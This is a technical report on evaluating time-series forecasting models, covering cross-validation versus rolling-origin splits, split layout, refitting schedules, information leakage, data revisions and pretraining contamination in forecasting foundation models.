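Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, compared six ways of selecting a model, some based on cross-validation and some on the last part of the series, using four regression methods on simulated and real data. They found that the theoretical flaws of cross-validation did no harm in practice, and that cross-validation selected models more robustly than testing on the last part alone. They recommended blocked cross-validation as the standard procedure. People sometimes cite the paper for the opposite view. For example, *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasts, cites it when calling rolling-origin evaluation the most appropriate approach.

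The 2018 paper also reported a simulation of 1,000 series, each with 200 values, from each of three stationary processes. Cross-validation estimated the prediction error more accurately than a test on the last part of each series, as long as the model was correctly specified.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2020), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, objected that this line of work used stationary, mostly artificial series and that its comparison favoured cross-validation. The studies averaged the cross-validation error over K test sets but tested the forward method on a single holdout period at the end of the series. Tashman (2000) had already recommended using several test periods.

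Their own study compared eleven schemes. They set aside the last 30% of each series, used each scheme to estimate a model's RMSE from the first 70%, and then trained the model on that 70% and measured its actual RMSE on the rest. The best scheme was the one whose estimate came closest to the actual RMSE. All forecasts were one step ahead and used only lagged values. One scheme, repeated holdout, picks ten origins at random, trains on a window before each origin containing 60% of the observations, and tests on the next 10%. In this report's terms, it is a rolling-origin evaluation with a sliding window and randomly placed origins.

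On simulated stationary series, cross-validation beat the single holdout, as in the earlier papers, but so did most of the forward schemes that no earlier comparison had included. On one of the three processes, repeated holdout was more accurate than shuffled cross-validation, and the best scheme tested successive blocks in date order.

The real data were 174 series from finance, energy, weather and other fields, each with at least 500 observations. A statistical test classed 97 as stationary and 77 as non-stationary. On the stationary series, blocked cross-validation was the most accurate method and significantly better than repeated holdout. On the non-stationary series, repeated holdout was significantly more accurate than the other methods, and blocked cross-validation came second. Shuffled cross-validation was among the worst on the stationary series and the worst on the non-stationary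 ones, and it tended to underestimate the error. Repeated holdout beat the single holdout on both groups, which supports the complaint about the earlier comparisons.

These results are average ranks, and the ranks varied a lot from series to series. They also depend on which series are included. A preprint of the same study (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) used only 62 real series, 31 of them stationary, and shuffled cross-validation ranked first on the stationary ones. That result did not hold in the larger sample. Repeated holdout's advantage on non-stationary series appears in both versions, so it deserves more weight.

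### When the series drifts

Real series differ in too many ways to show how much drift it takes to make cross-validation unreliable. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, simulated autoregressive series and changed one property at a time, with 1,000 series of 10,000 values for each kind of change. Schnaubelt measured the true error on the last 20% of each series, as the share of the variance that the model failed to explain. The table gives the typical gap between the estimated and true shares for a linear model, in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error that Schnaubelt reports.

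| What changes over time | Shuffled | Blocked | Forward, next block | Forward, all later data | Last 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Average level jumps | 16.1 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| Lag coefficients shrink by 10% | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Lag coefficients jump | 13.4 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Lag coefficients cycle | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

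Both forward columns are rolling-origin evaluations with an expanding window. One tests each model on only the next block, and the other tests it on everything after the origin.

When nothing changes over time, cross-validation performs slightly better than the forward schemes. When the lag coefficients drift in one direction, the forward schemes are clearly better, and after large jumps, testing on the most recent tenth of the data works best. Cross-validation is better again when the changes are cyclical, because old conditions return. Dropping observations around the test blocks made almost no difference in any of these cases, as expected from Bergmeir and colleagues' result, since every model had enough lags.

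Schnaubelt explains the pattern as a trade-off between two errors. Forward schemes train on less data, which makes each model worse than the final one, a problem that matters less as the series grows. Cross-validation tests on conditions that no longer hold, and more data from the same history doesn't fix that. When coefficients shrank by 10%, cross-validation was better below about 2,000 observations and forward schemes were better above that. With the full 10,000 observations, forward schemes were better once the shrinkage passed about 6%, and testing on the last block alone was best beyond 18%.

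A test on stock returns came out the same way. The models predicted whether each of 250 S&P 500 stocks would beat the median that day. For a random forest, shuffled cross-validation missed the true error rate by about 1.0 percentage points, and the better forward scheme missed it by 0.5. Models for this task are typically right about 54% of the time, four points better than guessing, so half a point is a sizeable part of their advantage.

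### Choosing a scheme

Rolling-origin evaluation is needed from the start when the forecast is more than one step ahead, when the model uses inputs other than the series' own past, or when the series has a trend or drift that differencing does not remove. Bergmeir and colleagues' result covers none of these cases.

If none applies, the analyst fits the model and runs the Ljung-Box test on its residuals, adding lags to the model until it passes. If it never passes, blocked cross-validation with a gap is the least bad way to use all the data, and rolling origins are the alternative if there is enough data for them. If it does pass, the choice depends on the length of the series. Blocked K-fold makes better use of the data when there are up to one or two thousand observations. With many more, rolling origins lose very little accuracy and protect against unnoticed drift.

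Shuffled K-fold is valid in that last case too, but there is seldom a reason to use it. In Schnaubelt's simulations, blocking performed almost as well as shuffling on stationary series and was much safer when the level moved. When the diagnosis is uncertain, the table above supports using the forward schemes, which lose a tenth or two of a point if nothing is changing and gain more than a full point if the coefficients are shrinking. The shop's owner plans a quarter at a time and needs forecasts up to three months ahead, which meets the first condition. The four rolling origins are the right test for that plan, even though they leave half the year untested.

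## Laying out the rolling-origin splits

The shop's year of data allows only four origins, few enough to lay out by hand, but a longer series needs a rule. Four numbers determine the layout: the series length N, the length m of the first training set, the longest horizon H, and the step s, which is how many periods the origin moves each time.

### The procedure

1. Put the first origin at period m.
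2. Fit the model on the data up to the origin.
3. Forecast each of the next H periods.
4. Subtract each forecast from the actual value and store the error with its origin and horizon.
5. Move the origin forward by s periods.
6. If at least H periods of data remain after the new origin, return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

```
origin = m
while origin + H <= N:
    train = y[1 .. origin]            # sliding window: y[origin-m+1 .. origin]
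    model = fit(train)
    for h = 1 .. H:
        error[origin, h] = y[origin+h] - forecast(model, train, h)
    origin = origin + s
```

The last origin has to leave H periods to score. Origin number K sits at period m + (K − 1)s, so m + (K − 1)s + H can be at most N. The largest whole number that satisfies this is

K = floor((N − m − H) / s) + 1

where floor means rounding down. For the shop, N = 12, m = 6, H = 3 and s = 1, which gives the four origins from June to September.

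For example, five years of monthly data give N = 60. With m = 36, H = 6 and s = 3, K = floor(18 / 3) + 1 = 7.

| Origin (month) | Training months, expanding window | Training months, sliding window | Test months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1–36 | 1–36 | 37–42 |
| 39 | 1–39 | 4–39 | 40–45 |
| 42 | 1–42 | 7–42 | 43–48 |
| 45 | 1–45 | 10–45 | 46–51 |
| 48 | 1–48 | 13–48 | 49–54 |
| 51 | 1–51 | 16–51 | 52–57 |
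| 54 | 1–54 | 19–54 | 55–60 |

Seven origins with six forecasts each make 42 scored forecasts, seven at each horizon, covering 24 distinct months. Months 40 to 57 each fall in two test sets. Month 40, for example, is forecast four months ahead from month 36 and one month ahead from month 39. The first three and last three test months fall in only one test set, so a plain average over all 42 forecasts gives the middle months more weight.

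### The first training set

A longer first training set makes the early models better but leaves less data to test on. The example has eleven origins with m = 24 but three with m = 48, and those three test only the final year.

The minimum length of the training window depends on the model. One year of monthly data contains a single value for each calendar month, so a model with a yearly pattern cannot separate a December peak from growth during the year. It needs at least two years of data, and preferably three. A model that uses the value from the same month last year as an input also loses the first 12 rows of its training table, so 36 months of data leave 24 rows for fitting.

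The test period should cover at least a full year of a seasonal series, which limits how large m can be. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reserves 364 days of daily data or 52 weeks of weekly data for this reason. In the 60-month example, m = 36 leaves two full years for testing, so the test period includes each calendar month twice.

When a dataset has many series, the minimum history also determines which ones can be included. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, kept only products with at least two years of daily sales, which cut a Walmart dataset from 30,490 series to 28,298. Such a test doesn't measure forecast accuracy for recently launched products, which a retailer also has to forecast.

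### Horizon and step

H should match the decision that depends on the forecast, as it did for the shop's monthly and quarterly orders. If a supplier needs exactly six months' notice, only the errors at horizon 6 matter. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that very long horizons mix different problems, because the most recent values may dominate the forecast one step ahead but be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where the trend and seasons matter most. A longer horizon also leaves fewer origins, and H = 12 would reduce the seven in the example to five.

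The natural step is the interval at which people will issue forecasts in practice. The table shows how other steps change the 60-month example.

| Step | Origins | Forecasts scored | Distinct months tested | Times each month is scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 114 | 24 | 1 to 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 42 | 24 | 1 or 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 1 |

A step of 1 gives the most errors at each horizon. It also shows how much the forecast for a given month changes as that month approaches, which matters to a buyer who has to revise orders. *Analyzing the retraining frequency* uses a step of 1 partly for this reason. The 114 errors at a step of 1 come from the same 24 months as the 24 errors at a step of 6.

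If the step is greater than 1 and divides evenly into the season, each horizon is tested on only some months of the year. Suppose month 1 is a January. With s = 3, every one-month-ahead forecast is for January, April, July or October, and December appears only three or six months ahead. With s = 12, the test never reaches the second half of any year. A step of 1 avoids both problems.

Several origins are important because errors vary a lot between them. tidymodels' *Modeling time series with tidy resampling* uses 309 months of US alcohol sales with m = 240, H = 12 and s = 1, which gives 58 origins. The average percentage error over the following year was 3.7%, but it ranged from 2.4% to 5.5% depending on the origin, and a single forward split would have produced only one of those 58 figures.

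### Expanding or sliding window

Old data help if the series still behaves as it used to and hurt if it doesn't. Suppose monthly sales average 100 through month 30 and 120 after that, with random noise of standard deviation 10. The model predicts the average of its training data. At origin 54, the average over an expanding window is about 108.9, which is 11.1 too low. A sliding window of 24 months contains only the new level and gives about 120. If the level had never changed, the expanding window would have been the better choice, because its average has a standard error of 10/√54 ≈ 1.4, compared with 10/√24 ≈ 2.0 for the sliding window.

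Most practitioners favour the expanding window, especially for short series, according to *The cost of ensembling*. Hewamalage and colleagues add that the choice of window makes little difference to exponential smoothing, which already gives old observations very little weight. It can matter for machine-learning models that give old and recent observations equal weight. For short series, Hewamalage and colleagues also suggest expanding the window until it reaches a set length, then sliding it.

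*The Quarter-Hour Effect* (2026) uses a sliding window on cryptocurrency futures prices, where the relation between inputs and returns changes over time. For each month from July 2021 to October 2024, it refits the models on only the previous six months, then forecasts every quarter-hour of that month. This requires 40 fits per asset and specification for about 117,000 forecast points.

A window length that suits one series may not suit another, so it helps to run the evaluation with two or three lengths. If the preferred model changes with the length, the analyst should report that.

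### Refitting or only updating the inputs

At each new origin, the analyst can either refit the model or update it without changing the coefficients. In both cases, the forecast starts from the latest value.

Refitting at every origin takes seven fits in the example, and refitting at every second origin takes four. If the analyst fits only once, at month 36, the training lag (the time from the last month used in fitting to the first month forecast) grows from 1 month to 19 by the last origin. Many studies refit at some origins but not all. *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification* (2026), on financial volatility, refits every six observations and adds each new observation to the inputs between refits. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that for recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state along the series, even updating without refitting requires stepping through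 the whole series to rebuild that state.

Refitting often may matter less than forecasters assume. Zanotti compared schedules from continuous refitting to none at all, using ten global models (models trained on all the series together) on the Walmart series and on weekly sales of 15,053 products from other retailers. Refitting less often preserved accuracy and reduced computation. Zanotti notes that Spiliotis and Petropoulos had already found the same for exponential smoothing fitted to one series at a time. Both results concern specific families of models. A global model can draw on patterns shared by thousands of products, but a model of a single series can't do this when the level of that series jumps. According to the documentation for skforecast, a Python forecasting library, a model trained only once may lose predictive power over time.

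The refitting schedule can also change which model looks best. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026) tested models that forecast daily particle pollution one to seven days ahead, using two methods over the same final two years. The rolling-origin version refitted the models every month. The static version fitted them once, on the first 75% of the earlier history, so at the median European station the training data ended about 637 days before the test began. The two versions ranked the models differently. The static models had older training data and less of it, and the comparison does not separate these two causes.

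The safest rule is to test on the schedule planned for real use. If a company will refit its model once a year, refitting every month in the test will probably make the forecasts look too good.

### The end of the series

The formula for K gives every origin a full horizon. You can also keep moving the origin and let the last test sets shrink. In the example, this adds an origin at month 57 with only three months to forecast, for a total of eight origins and 45 forecasts.

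Svetunkov's guide to the R package greybox, hosted by the R Project, compares the two layouts on a series of 25 observations. With eight origins and forecasts up to three steps ahead, the first origin must be at observation 15 if every horizon is full. If the horizon can shrink near the end of the series, the first origin can be at 17, which gives the first model two more observations to learn from. The eight origins then produce 8 one-step, 7 two-step and 6 three-step forecasts. This helps when data are scarce, but short horizons are usually easier to forecast, so their larger share lowers a plain average of the errors. Average errors are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same layout.

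It is usually better to count origins backwards from the latest possible one, since the newest data are the most like the future. With s = 4, counting forwards from month 36 in the example gives origins at 36, 40, 44, 48 and 52, so the last test set ends at month 58 and the two newest months go unused. Counting backwards from month 54 gives 38, 42, 46, 50 and 54, which includes the two newest months in the last test set and makes the first training set two months longer.

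With some software, the analyst has to notice these cases. By default, an older version of skforecast's backtesting function allows the last test set to be incomplete. If that option is turned off, the function discards the latest observations. R-bloggers' *Time series cross-validation using fable* builds 207 training sets from 218 quarters of Australian beer production, starting with 12 quarters and adding one at a time. For one-quarter-ahead forecasts, the formula gives 206. The extra training set contains the whole series, so there are no later observations to test its forecast against.

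### Many related series

A global model needs the same cut-off date for all its series. Suppose one shop has records for 2019 to 2023 and another for 2021 to 2025, and the analyst trains on the first 80% of each. The first shop's test year is 2023, but the training data include the second shop's sales for 2023 and 2024. If a recession hit both shops in 2023, the model would be fitted to its effects on the second shop before being tested on the first. Ending the training data for both shops at the end of 2022 fixes this, but leaves only two years of training data for the second shop.

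Hewamalage and colleagues describe this as a real risk in forecasting competitions such as M3 and M4, whose series are not aligned in time. Business series usually share a calendar, so the risk is smaller, but the code still has to split by date. scikit-learn's *TimeSeriesSplit*, a widely used Python tool, splits by row position. If daily records for 38 houses are stacked one house after another, with 1,861 rows each, its default first split would train on all dates for about six houses and test on the next six. The solution is to split the list of dates, then collect every house's rows for the dates in each part.

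### The household electricity benchmark

*Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* illustrates most of these choices. Its 38 houses in Erbil, Iraq, all have complete daily records from 14 May 2020 to 17 June 2025, so one cut-off date works for every house. The last 359 days are the test period, and the 180 days before it are for tuning and early stopping.

In the notation above, N = 1,861, m = 1,502, H = 30 and s = 7. Since (1,861 − 1,502 − 30) / 7 = 47, K = 48 with no days left over. Counting back from the end of the record, the origins run from 23 June 2024 to 18 May 2025. Forecasts are scored over the next day, the next 7 days and all 30 days. A pre-trained model called Chronos-2 is the most accurate at one day, and combinations of several models are the most accurate at 30.

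The benchmark refits its statistical models and boosted trees at every fourth origin, or every 28 days. It trains its neural networks once, before the test period, and applies them unchanged at all 48 origins. The pre-trained models need no fitting and receive up to 512 days of each house's history. By the last origin, the data used to train the networks is at least 329 days old. The benchmark attributes the networks' weak results to the small dataset, which is plausible, but with these splits we can't rule out that the lack of refitting also contributed.

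All 48 origins are Sundays, so each horizon always falls on the same weekday. The main combined model's error peaks at 5, 12, 19 and 26 days ahead, all Fridays, when household use is less regular. A reader of the error curve could mistake these peaks for an effect of how far ahead the forecast is. The weekly step is still sensible if a utility would issue its forecasts every Sunday.

The winter results show why it helps to test from multiple origins. The combined model's scaled error, its average error relative to a forecast that repeats the value from a week earlier, was 0.49 for the week after 24 November 2024 and 1.17 for the week after 1 December, when the heating season began abruptly. A single forward split on either date would have been very misleading. The benchmark still contains only one start of winter, and adding more origins within the same year would not add another.

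### Computing cost

The total number of fits is the product of the numbers of refits, models, settings and random seeds. *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification* tries nine network configurations with three seeds each, or 27 runs per network type and asset. It starts testing after the first 60% of the data, so refitting every six observations on a series of 1,000 would mean 67 fits per run and about 1,800 per network type and asset.

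Expanding windows add to this because the later fits use more data. The 207 training sets for Australian beer contain 23,805 rows in total, although the series has only 218 quarters. With seven origins, the difference between expanding and sliding windows is small. The 60-month example trains on a total of 315 months with an expanding window and 252 with a sliding one.

Running time varies widely between methods. Over all 48 origins of the electricity benchmark, exponential smoothing took 4.6 minutes and an automatic search over ARIMA models, a standard statistical family, took 17. The benchmark fits the ARIMA search on only the most recent 730 days to keep its running time manageable. The slowest neural network took 55 minutes for three seeds, despite training only once per seed, and Chronos-2 took 8.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Refitting exponential smoothing at every origin would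 have taken roughly four times as long, still under half an hour, so there is little reason to refit methods like this less often.

When fitting takes a lot of computation, refitting less often is usually the first thing to try, because it keeps all the origins and scored forecasts. A longer step between origins discards test cases, and it saves less computation if the model is rarely refitted anyway. Fits at different origins can also run in parallel, though Svetunkov notes that this may be slower than running them one after another when there are few origins or the series is short.

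### What common software does by default

Default settings differ enough that two packages can report quite different errors for the same model and data. Unit8's *Fast Fourier Transform*, a manual page for the Python library Darts, lists the options of the library's backtest function. *cross_validation* is the equivalent page for Facebook's forecasting package Prophet, and Nixtla, which makes several forecasting libraries, documents its own function in a tutorial. The table applies the three functions' defaults to the 60-month example.

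| Software | Default | Result on 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 5 splits, expanding window, equal test sets | Origins 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, each with 10 test months |
| Unit8 (Darts) | Horizon 1, step 1, expanding window, refit at every origin | One-month-ahead forecasts from the first month at which the model can train |
| *cross_validation* (Prophet) | Step of half the horizon, first training set of three horizons, counting back from the end | With H = 6, an origin every 3 months up to month 54, the earliest with about a year and a half of data |
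| Nixtla | One window | With H = 6, a single forward split at month 54 |

None of these gives the seven-origin layout. By default, scikit-learn's first training set is shorter than a year, which is too short for a seasonal model. Four splits with six test months each give origins 36, 42, 48 and 54, but scikit-learn's test sets never overlap, so it can't produce the seven overlapping ones. Darts tests only one step ahead unless the analyst sets a horizon. It also fits and tests each series separately by default, so a global model needs the option that restricts the test to dates all series share.

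Refitting defaults differ too. In the guide to NeuralForecast, Nixtla's library for neural networks, the model trains once on the first 300 of 700 hours and then forecasts four blocks of 100 hours. The analyst has to turn on refitting at each block.

Similar-looking arguments can also mean different things. *Fixed window approach*, a guide to an R package for time-series cross-validation, forecasts 24 hours at a time from a sliding window of 2,400 hours and skips 23 observations between splits, which moves the origin by 24 hours. Setting the skip to 24 would move the origin by 25 hours, so each forecast would start an hour later in the day than the one before. Printing the dates of the first two splits and the last one, and comparing the number of splits with K, catches most of these mistakes.

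## Keeping later information out of each split

Even when the data are split by date, a row dated before the forecast origin can contain information from after it. Training on information that nobody could have had at the origin is called leakage, and it usually makes the measured error too low. Rolling origins add to the risk because, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, data pass from the test set into the training set each time the origin moves, and the same code usually handles both sets.

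One way to catch many of these faults is to pick an origin, overwrite every value dated after it with absurd numbers, and rerun the whole process from the raw data. If the forecasts change, information from after the origin is reaching the model. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) includes a similar check, which alters every later correction to the data and confirms that the forecasts stay the same. Overwriting later values cannot reveal later information that is already in the values before the origin, or in the weights of a model that someone else trained.

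### Scaling, gap-filling and choosing inputs

Many models train on values scaled by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. An analyst who scales the whole series before splitting it puts information from after the origin into every training row. For example, suppose a series rises by one a month, from 1 in month 1 to 60 in month 60, and the origin is month 48. The mean of the whole series is 30.5, but the mean of the values available at the origin is 24.5.

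| | Using all 60 values | Using the 48 values at the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30.5 | 24.5 |
| Standard deviation | 17.3 | 13.9 |
| Scaled value of month 48 | 1.01 | 1.70 |
| RMSE over months 49–60 of forecasting the mean | 24.2 | 30.2 |
| Highest possible forecast, if output cannot exceed the top of the scale | 60 | 48 |

The effect of the leak depends on the model. Ordinary linear regression with a constant term gives the same forecasts whether the scaling uses all the data or only the training data, because its coefficients adjust for the difference. A model that pulls its forecasts towards the average benefits from the leak. The last row of the table applies to a neural network whose output cannot exceed 1, trained on data scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the scaling uses all 60 values, the network can forecast the final month correctly, but if it uses only the first 48, the network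 can never forecast more than 48.

Filling gaps can cause the same problem. If the value for month 48 is missing, a straight line between months 47 and 49 gives exactly 48, but month 49 is in the test period. At the origin, an analyst could only carry forward month 47's value of 47. Ahmed fills gaps forwards only and adds an input that marks which values were missing. A five-month average centred on month 47 also uses month 49. Hewamalage and colleagues note that trend-and-season decompositions and summary features of a series can cause the same problem, and warn that recalculating them for each input window can take a lot of computation.

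Choosing inputs using the whole series can make a useless model look accurate. Suppose the target is 60 months of pure noise and the analyst has 200 candidate inputs, which are also noise. The best of them will typically have a correlation of about 0.37 with the target. This correlation is about as strong in the test months as in the other months, because the analyst used all of them to choose the input. If the analyst uses only the first 48 months to choose, the chosen input's correlation with the target in the test months averages zero.

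In the loop from the previous section, all these steps belong inside `fit(train)`, so that the program repeats them at every origin.

### Predictors that nobody has at the origin

An electricity company forecasts tomorrow's demand from tomorrow's temperature. Suppose demand rises by 3 megawatt-hours for each degree the temperature falls, and other influences add noise with a standard deviation of 4 megawatt-hours. If the test uses the temperature that actually occurred, the best model has an MSE of 16. In use, the company has only a weather forecast. If that forecast has a standard error of 2 degrees, its errors add 3² × 2² = 36 to the MSE, which becomes 52, and the RMSE rises from 4 to 7.2. The test would therefore rank this model above one that ignores the weather and has an RMSE of 6, even though the second model would be more accurate in use.

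Some future values are known in advance, such as the day of the week, public holidays and prices the company has already set. For other values, the analyst can use the latest one available at the origin or an archived forecast issued by then. It is better still to fit the model on archived forecasts too, so that its coefficients account for forecast errors.

A test with the actual weather measures only how well the model turns weather into demand. The icebreaker models in the earlier section took wind and waves as inputs. A planner would have only forecasts of both for a coming voyage, so even the split by date probably understates the error in a real plan.

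The time of day when a forecast is made also matters. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that uses summary statistics for the whole of today. Nobody can run it before midnight, so for staff who work from nine to five it is effectively a same-day model. Publication delays cause the same problem with monthly data. If an agency releases the March figure in late April, a forecast made on 31 March cannot use it.

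### Targets that span several periods

Suppose the analyst builds one row per month, and each row's target is the total for the next three months. The target of row 46 is then the sum of months 47, 48 and 49. The diagram shows which months each row's target covers when the origin is month 48.

```
Month      45 46 47 48 | 49 50 51
Row 44      t  t  t    |
Row 45         t  t  t |
Row 46            t  t |  t           remove
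Row 47               t |  t  t        remove
Row 48                 |  t  t  t     the forecast

t = month in the row's target     | = origin
```

Splitting by row date puts rows 46 and 47 in the training set, although nobody could have calculated their targets at the end of month 48. Purging removes such rows by keeping a training row only if its target period ends on or before the origin.

The random walk from earlier, whose steps have a variance of 1, shows how large the effect can be. Let the target be the change over the next three months. The best possible forecast is zero, with an expected squared error of 3. A rule that repeats the target of row 47 shares two of its three steps with the outcome, so its error is the difference between the two remaining steps, and its expected squared error is 2. The rule scores better than the best possible forecast even though it has no predictive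 value. After purging, the latest row is 45, and the same rule has an expected squared error of 6.

The same applies to outcomes that arrive late. If a lender predicts whether a loan will default within a year, at the end of 2025 it knows the full outcome only for loans made by the end of 2024. Ahmed predicts a figure's value 180 days after its first publication, so trains only on figures first published at least 180 days before the origin.

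Some analysts leave a gap before every test set, whatever the target. When the target covers only one period, the gap removes the newest data, which the model would have in actual use, and makes the test too hard. When data arrive late, there should be a gap equal to the delay. K-fold schemes such as hv-block also need a gap after the test block. Marcos López de Prado, who developed purged cross-validation for finance in 2017, calls this second gap an embargo.

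### Figures that someone corrected later

Suppose the shop's September figure was 110 on the last day of the month and reached 118 only in October, when late orders came through. The owner's persistence forecast would have been 110, with errors of 13, 18 and 16 and an RMSE of 15.8. Using the corrected figure halves the RMSE to 7.9. The dates in that test are all in order, and the overwriting check finds no problem, because the September value is dated before the origin.

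Official statistics change in the same way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that the count of US jobs for March 2025 was 911,000 too high. The agency's final correction (2026) was 861,000, or 0.5%, compared with an average of 0.2% over the previous ten years. These corrections come once a year, when the agency replaces survey estimates with counts from tax records. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, reports an average of 12.9 revisions for each payroll figure, 10.3 for each GDP figure and 5.0 for each consumer price inflation figure. The revisions to consumer price inflation are very small, so the problem is much less serious for some series than for others.

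*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) examines a Google model that forecast past flu activity in US states. The model used corrected data, whereas the ensemble of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had worked live from incomplete reports. Google's advantage was largest where the last data point later changed by a quarter or more, with a score 31% better than the ensemble's. We would expect this pattern if part of the advantage came from the corrections, but it doesn't show how large that part was.

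The remedy is to load the version of the data that was current at the origin, often called the vintage. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes an archive that stores two dates with every value, the day of the events and the day of publication. Queries return the latest version by default, so an analyst who omits the publication date gets corrected data without any warning. ALFRED, an archive at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, keeps past versions of US economic series. Ahmed adds that each training row should use the version that was current at its own date, and that a growth rate should take both figures from the same version.

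For some series, nobody kept the earlier versions. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* fitted and scored its hospital forecasts on finalized data and described this as an idealized setting.

The analyst also has to choose which version of the data counts as the outcome, preferably before seeing any scores. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* chose in advance the version available 100 days after the study ended, but corrections kept arriving for longer than expected. With later versions as the outcome, the average score got worse for every model except the leading one, which extended its lead.

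Using later corrections doesn't always lower the measured error. In a small simulation, Ahmed gave a simple model the corrected history. Its mean absolute error in forecasting the value in force after 180 days fell from 0.75 to 0.67, a difference that could be due to chance. Its error in forecasting the first published value rose from 0.98 to 1.17, because the corrections had removed early reporting errors that helped to predict the next error.

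### Cases that enter the data only when they finish

*Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) aims to predict, before a trial starts, whether it will have an unusually high rate of dosing errors. Hêche and colleagues collected 42,112 trials from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov and used only inputs available before each trial began. They included only trials that had finished or stopped early, because the others had no results yet.

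They first considered sorting the trials by start date and using the earliest 70% for training, the next 15% for validation and the latest 15% for testing. This would have filled the later sets with short trials, because a trial that started recently is in the data only if it has already ended. Short trials also tend to enrol fewer people.

Suppose a one-year trial and a five-year trial start every January, and an analyst collects all finished trials at the end of 2025. The collected trials that started in 2022 or later are all one-year trials, although half of the trials that began in those years will last five. If the analyst groups the trials by completion date instead, each recent year contains one trial of each kind.

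Hêche and colleagues therefore sorted trials by completion date, which made the training, validation and test sets more alike. This split still has a leak, though a smaller one. A trial that ran from 2015 to 2020 can land in the test set while trials that ended in 2019 are in training, and nobody had those results in 2015, when the prediction was due. A stricter test would train only on results available at the origin and test on trials that started afterwards, but early enough that nearly all of them have finished. In the simple case above, the last usable start date would be January 2021, so the test would lose several years of recent data.

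The same selection happens whenever the way a case turned out determines whether it is in the data. A retailer that tests its forecasts only on products still on sale today leaves out those it dropped for poor sales.

### Pretrained models

A pretrained forecasting model brings in information through its weights. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this from leakage through the inputs and notes that cleaning the dataset doesn't remove it. The problem is widespread because developers and testers use the same public archives. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* checked 401 datasets against the training data of 22 models and found that only 6% had not been used to train any of them.

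Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, compared TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026, with classical methods. Their main measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = mean of |y(T+h) − ŷ(T+h)| over h = 1 … H, divided by mean of |y(t) − y(t−m)| over t = m+1 … T

T is the origin, H is the longest horizon and m is the length of the season, which is 12 for monthly data. The denominator is the average error of repeating the value from one season earlier within the training period, so it uses nothing after the origin. For the shop's September forecasts with m = 1, the average error is 7.67 and the average monthly change up to September is 3.25, so the MASE is 2.36.

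One study took 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, whose data have been public for years, and forecast the next 18 months from up to three origins spaced a year apart.

| Method | Mean MASE |
|---|---|
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 0.907 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.914 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.923 |
| AutoETS (exponential smoothing) | 0.951 |
| Theta (a simple trend-and-smoothing method) | 0.970 |
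| Repeating the value from a year earlier | 1.280 |

TimesFM-3 was significantly better than the last three methods in the table and not significantly different from the first and third. Ebrahim and colleagues state that they cannot rule out that contamination gave it an advantage. The documented training data does not include M4 Monthly as a dataset, but Google has not documented the synthetic part, and copies of public series circulate under other names.

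Rolling the origin back can make this worse. The original versions of Chronos, another pretrained model, were trained on M4 Monthly with only the last 18 months of each series held out. With three origins a year apart, the earliest test period would lie entirely inside that training data, as would 12 months of the middle one.

Related series can also give a model information from the test period. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* describes an experiment on public transport in Madrid in which the researchers withheld the metro's passenger numbers from training. When the bus, road and train series stopped at the start of the test period, the mean absolute error for the metro was 439. When they continued through the test period, it was 248.

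Evidence on released models is more mixed. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared Chronos's forecasts for rain gauges in its training files with those for nearby gauges outside them. Chronos was no better on the gauges in its files, and the data were consistent with an advantage of at most 5 to 6% of its loss. When they planted copies of series in training data, most models needed between 8 and 80 exposures before they forecast a copied series noticeably better, while Chronos's original training covered each day of the gauge records about once. The older TimesFM models were the most sensitive to near-copies, so the Chronos result can't be assumed to hold for TimesFM-3.

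Large language models that make forecasts may be more exposed to later information through their training data than pretrained forecasting models are. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) split its test period at June 2024, the training cut-off of two language models. The language models' error was about 13% higher after that date, while the error of two pretrained forecasting models changed by less than 2%, so the later period was probably not much harder.

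### Why only later data or registered forecasts settle the question

Lists of training data may be incomplete, and tests for contamination can miss it. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) briefly retrain a model on a dataset and treat unusually fast improvement with little change in the weights as a sign that the dataset was in the original training data. Yang and colleagues used only the weight change, which did not separate the rain gauges in Chronos's training data from the others. An observation recorded after the developers froze the weights cannot have influenced them, and this can be checked from the dates alone.

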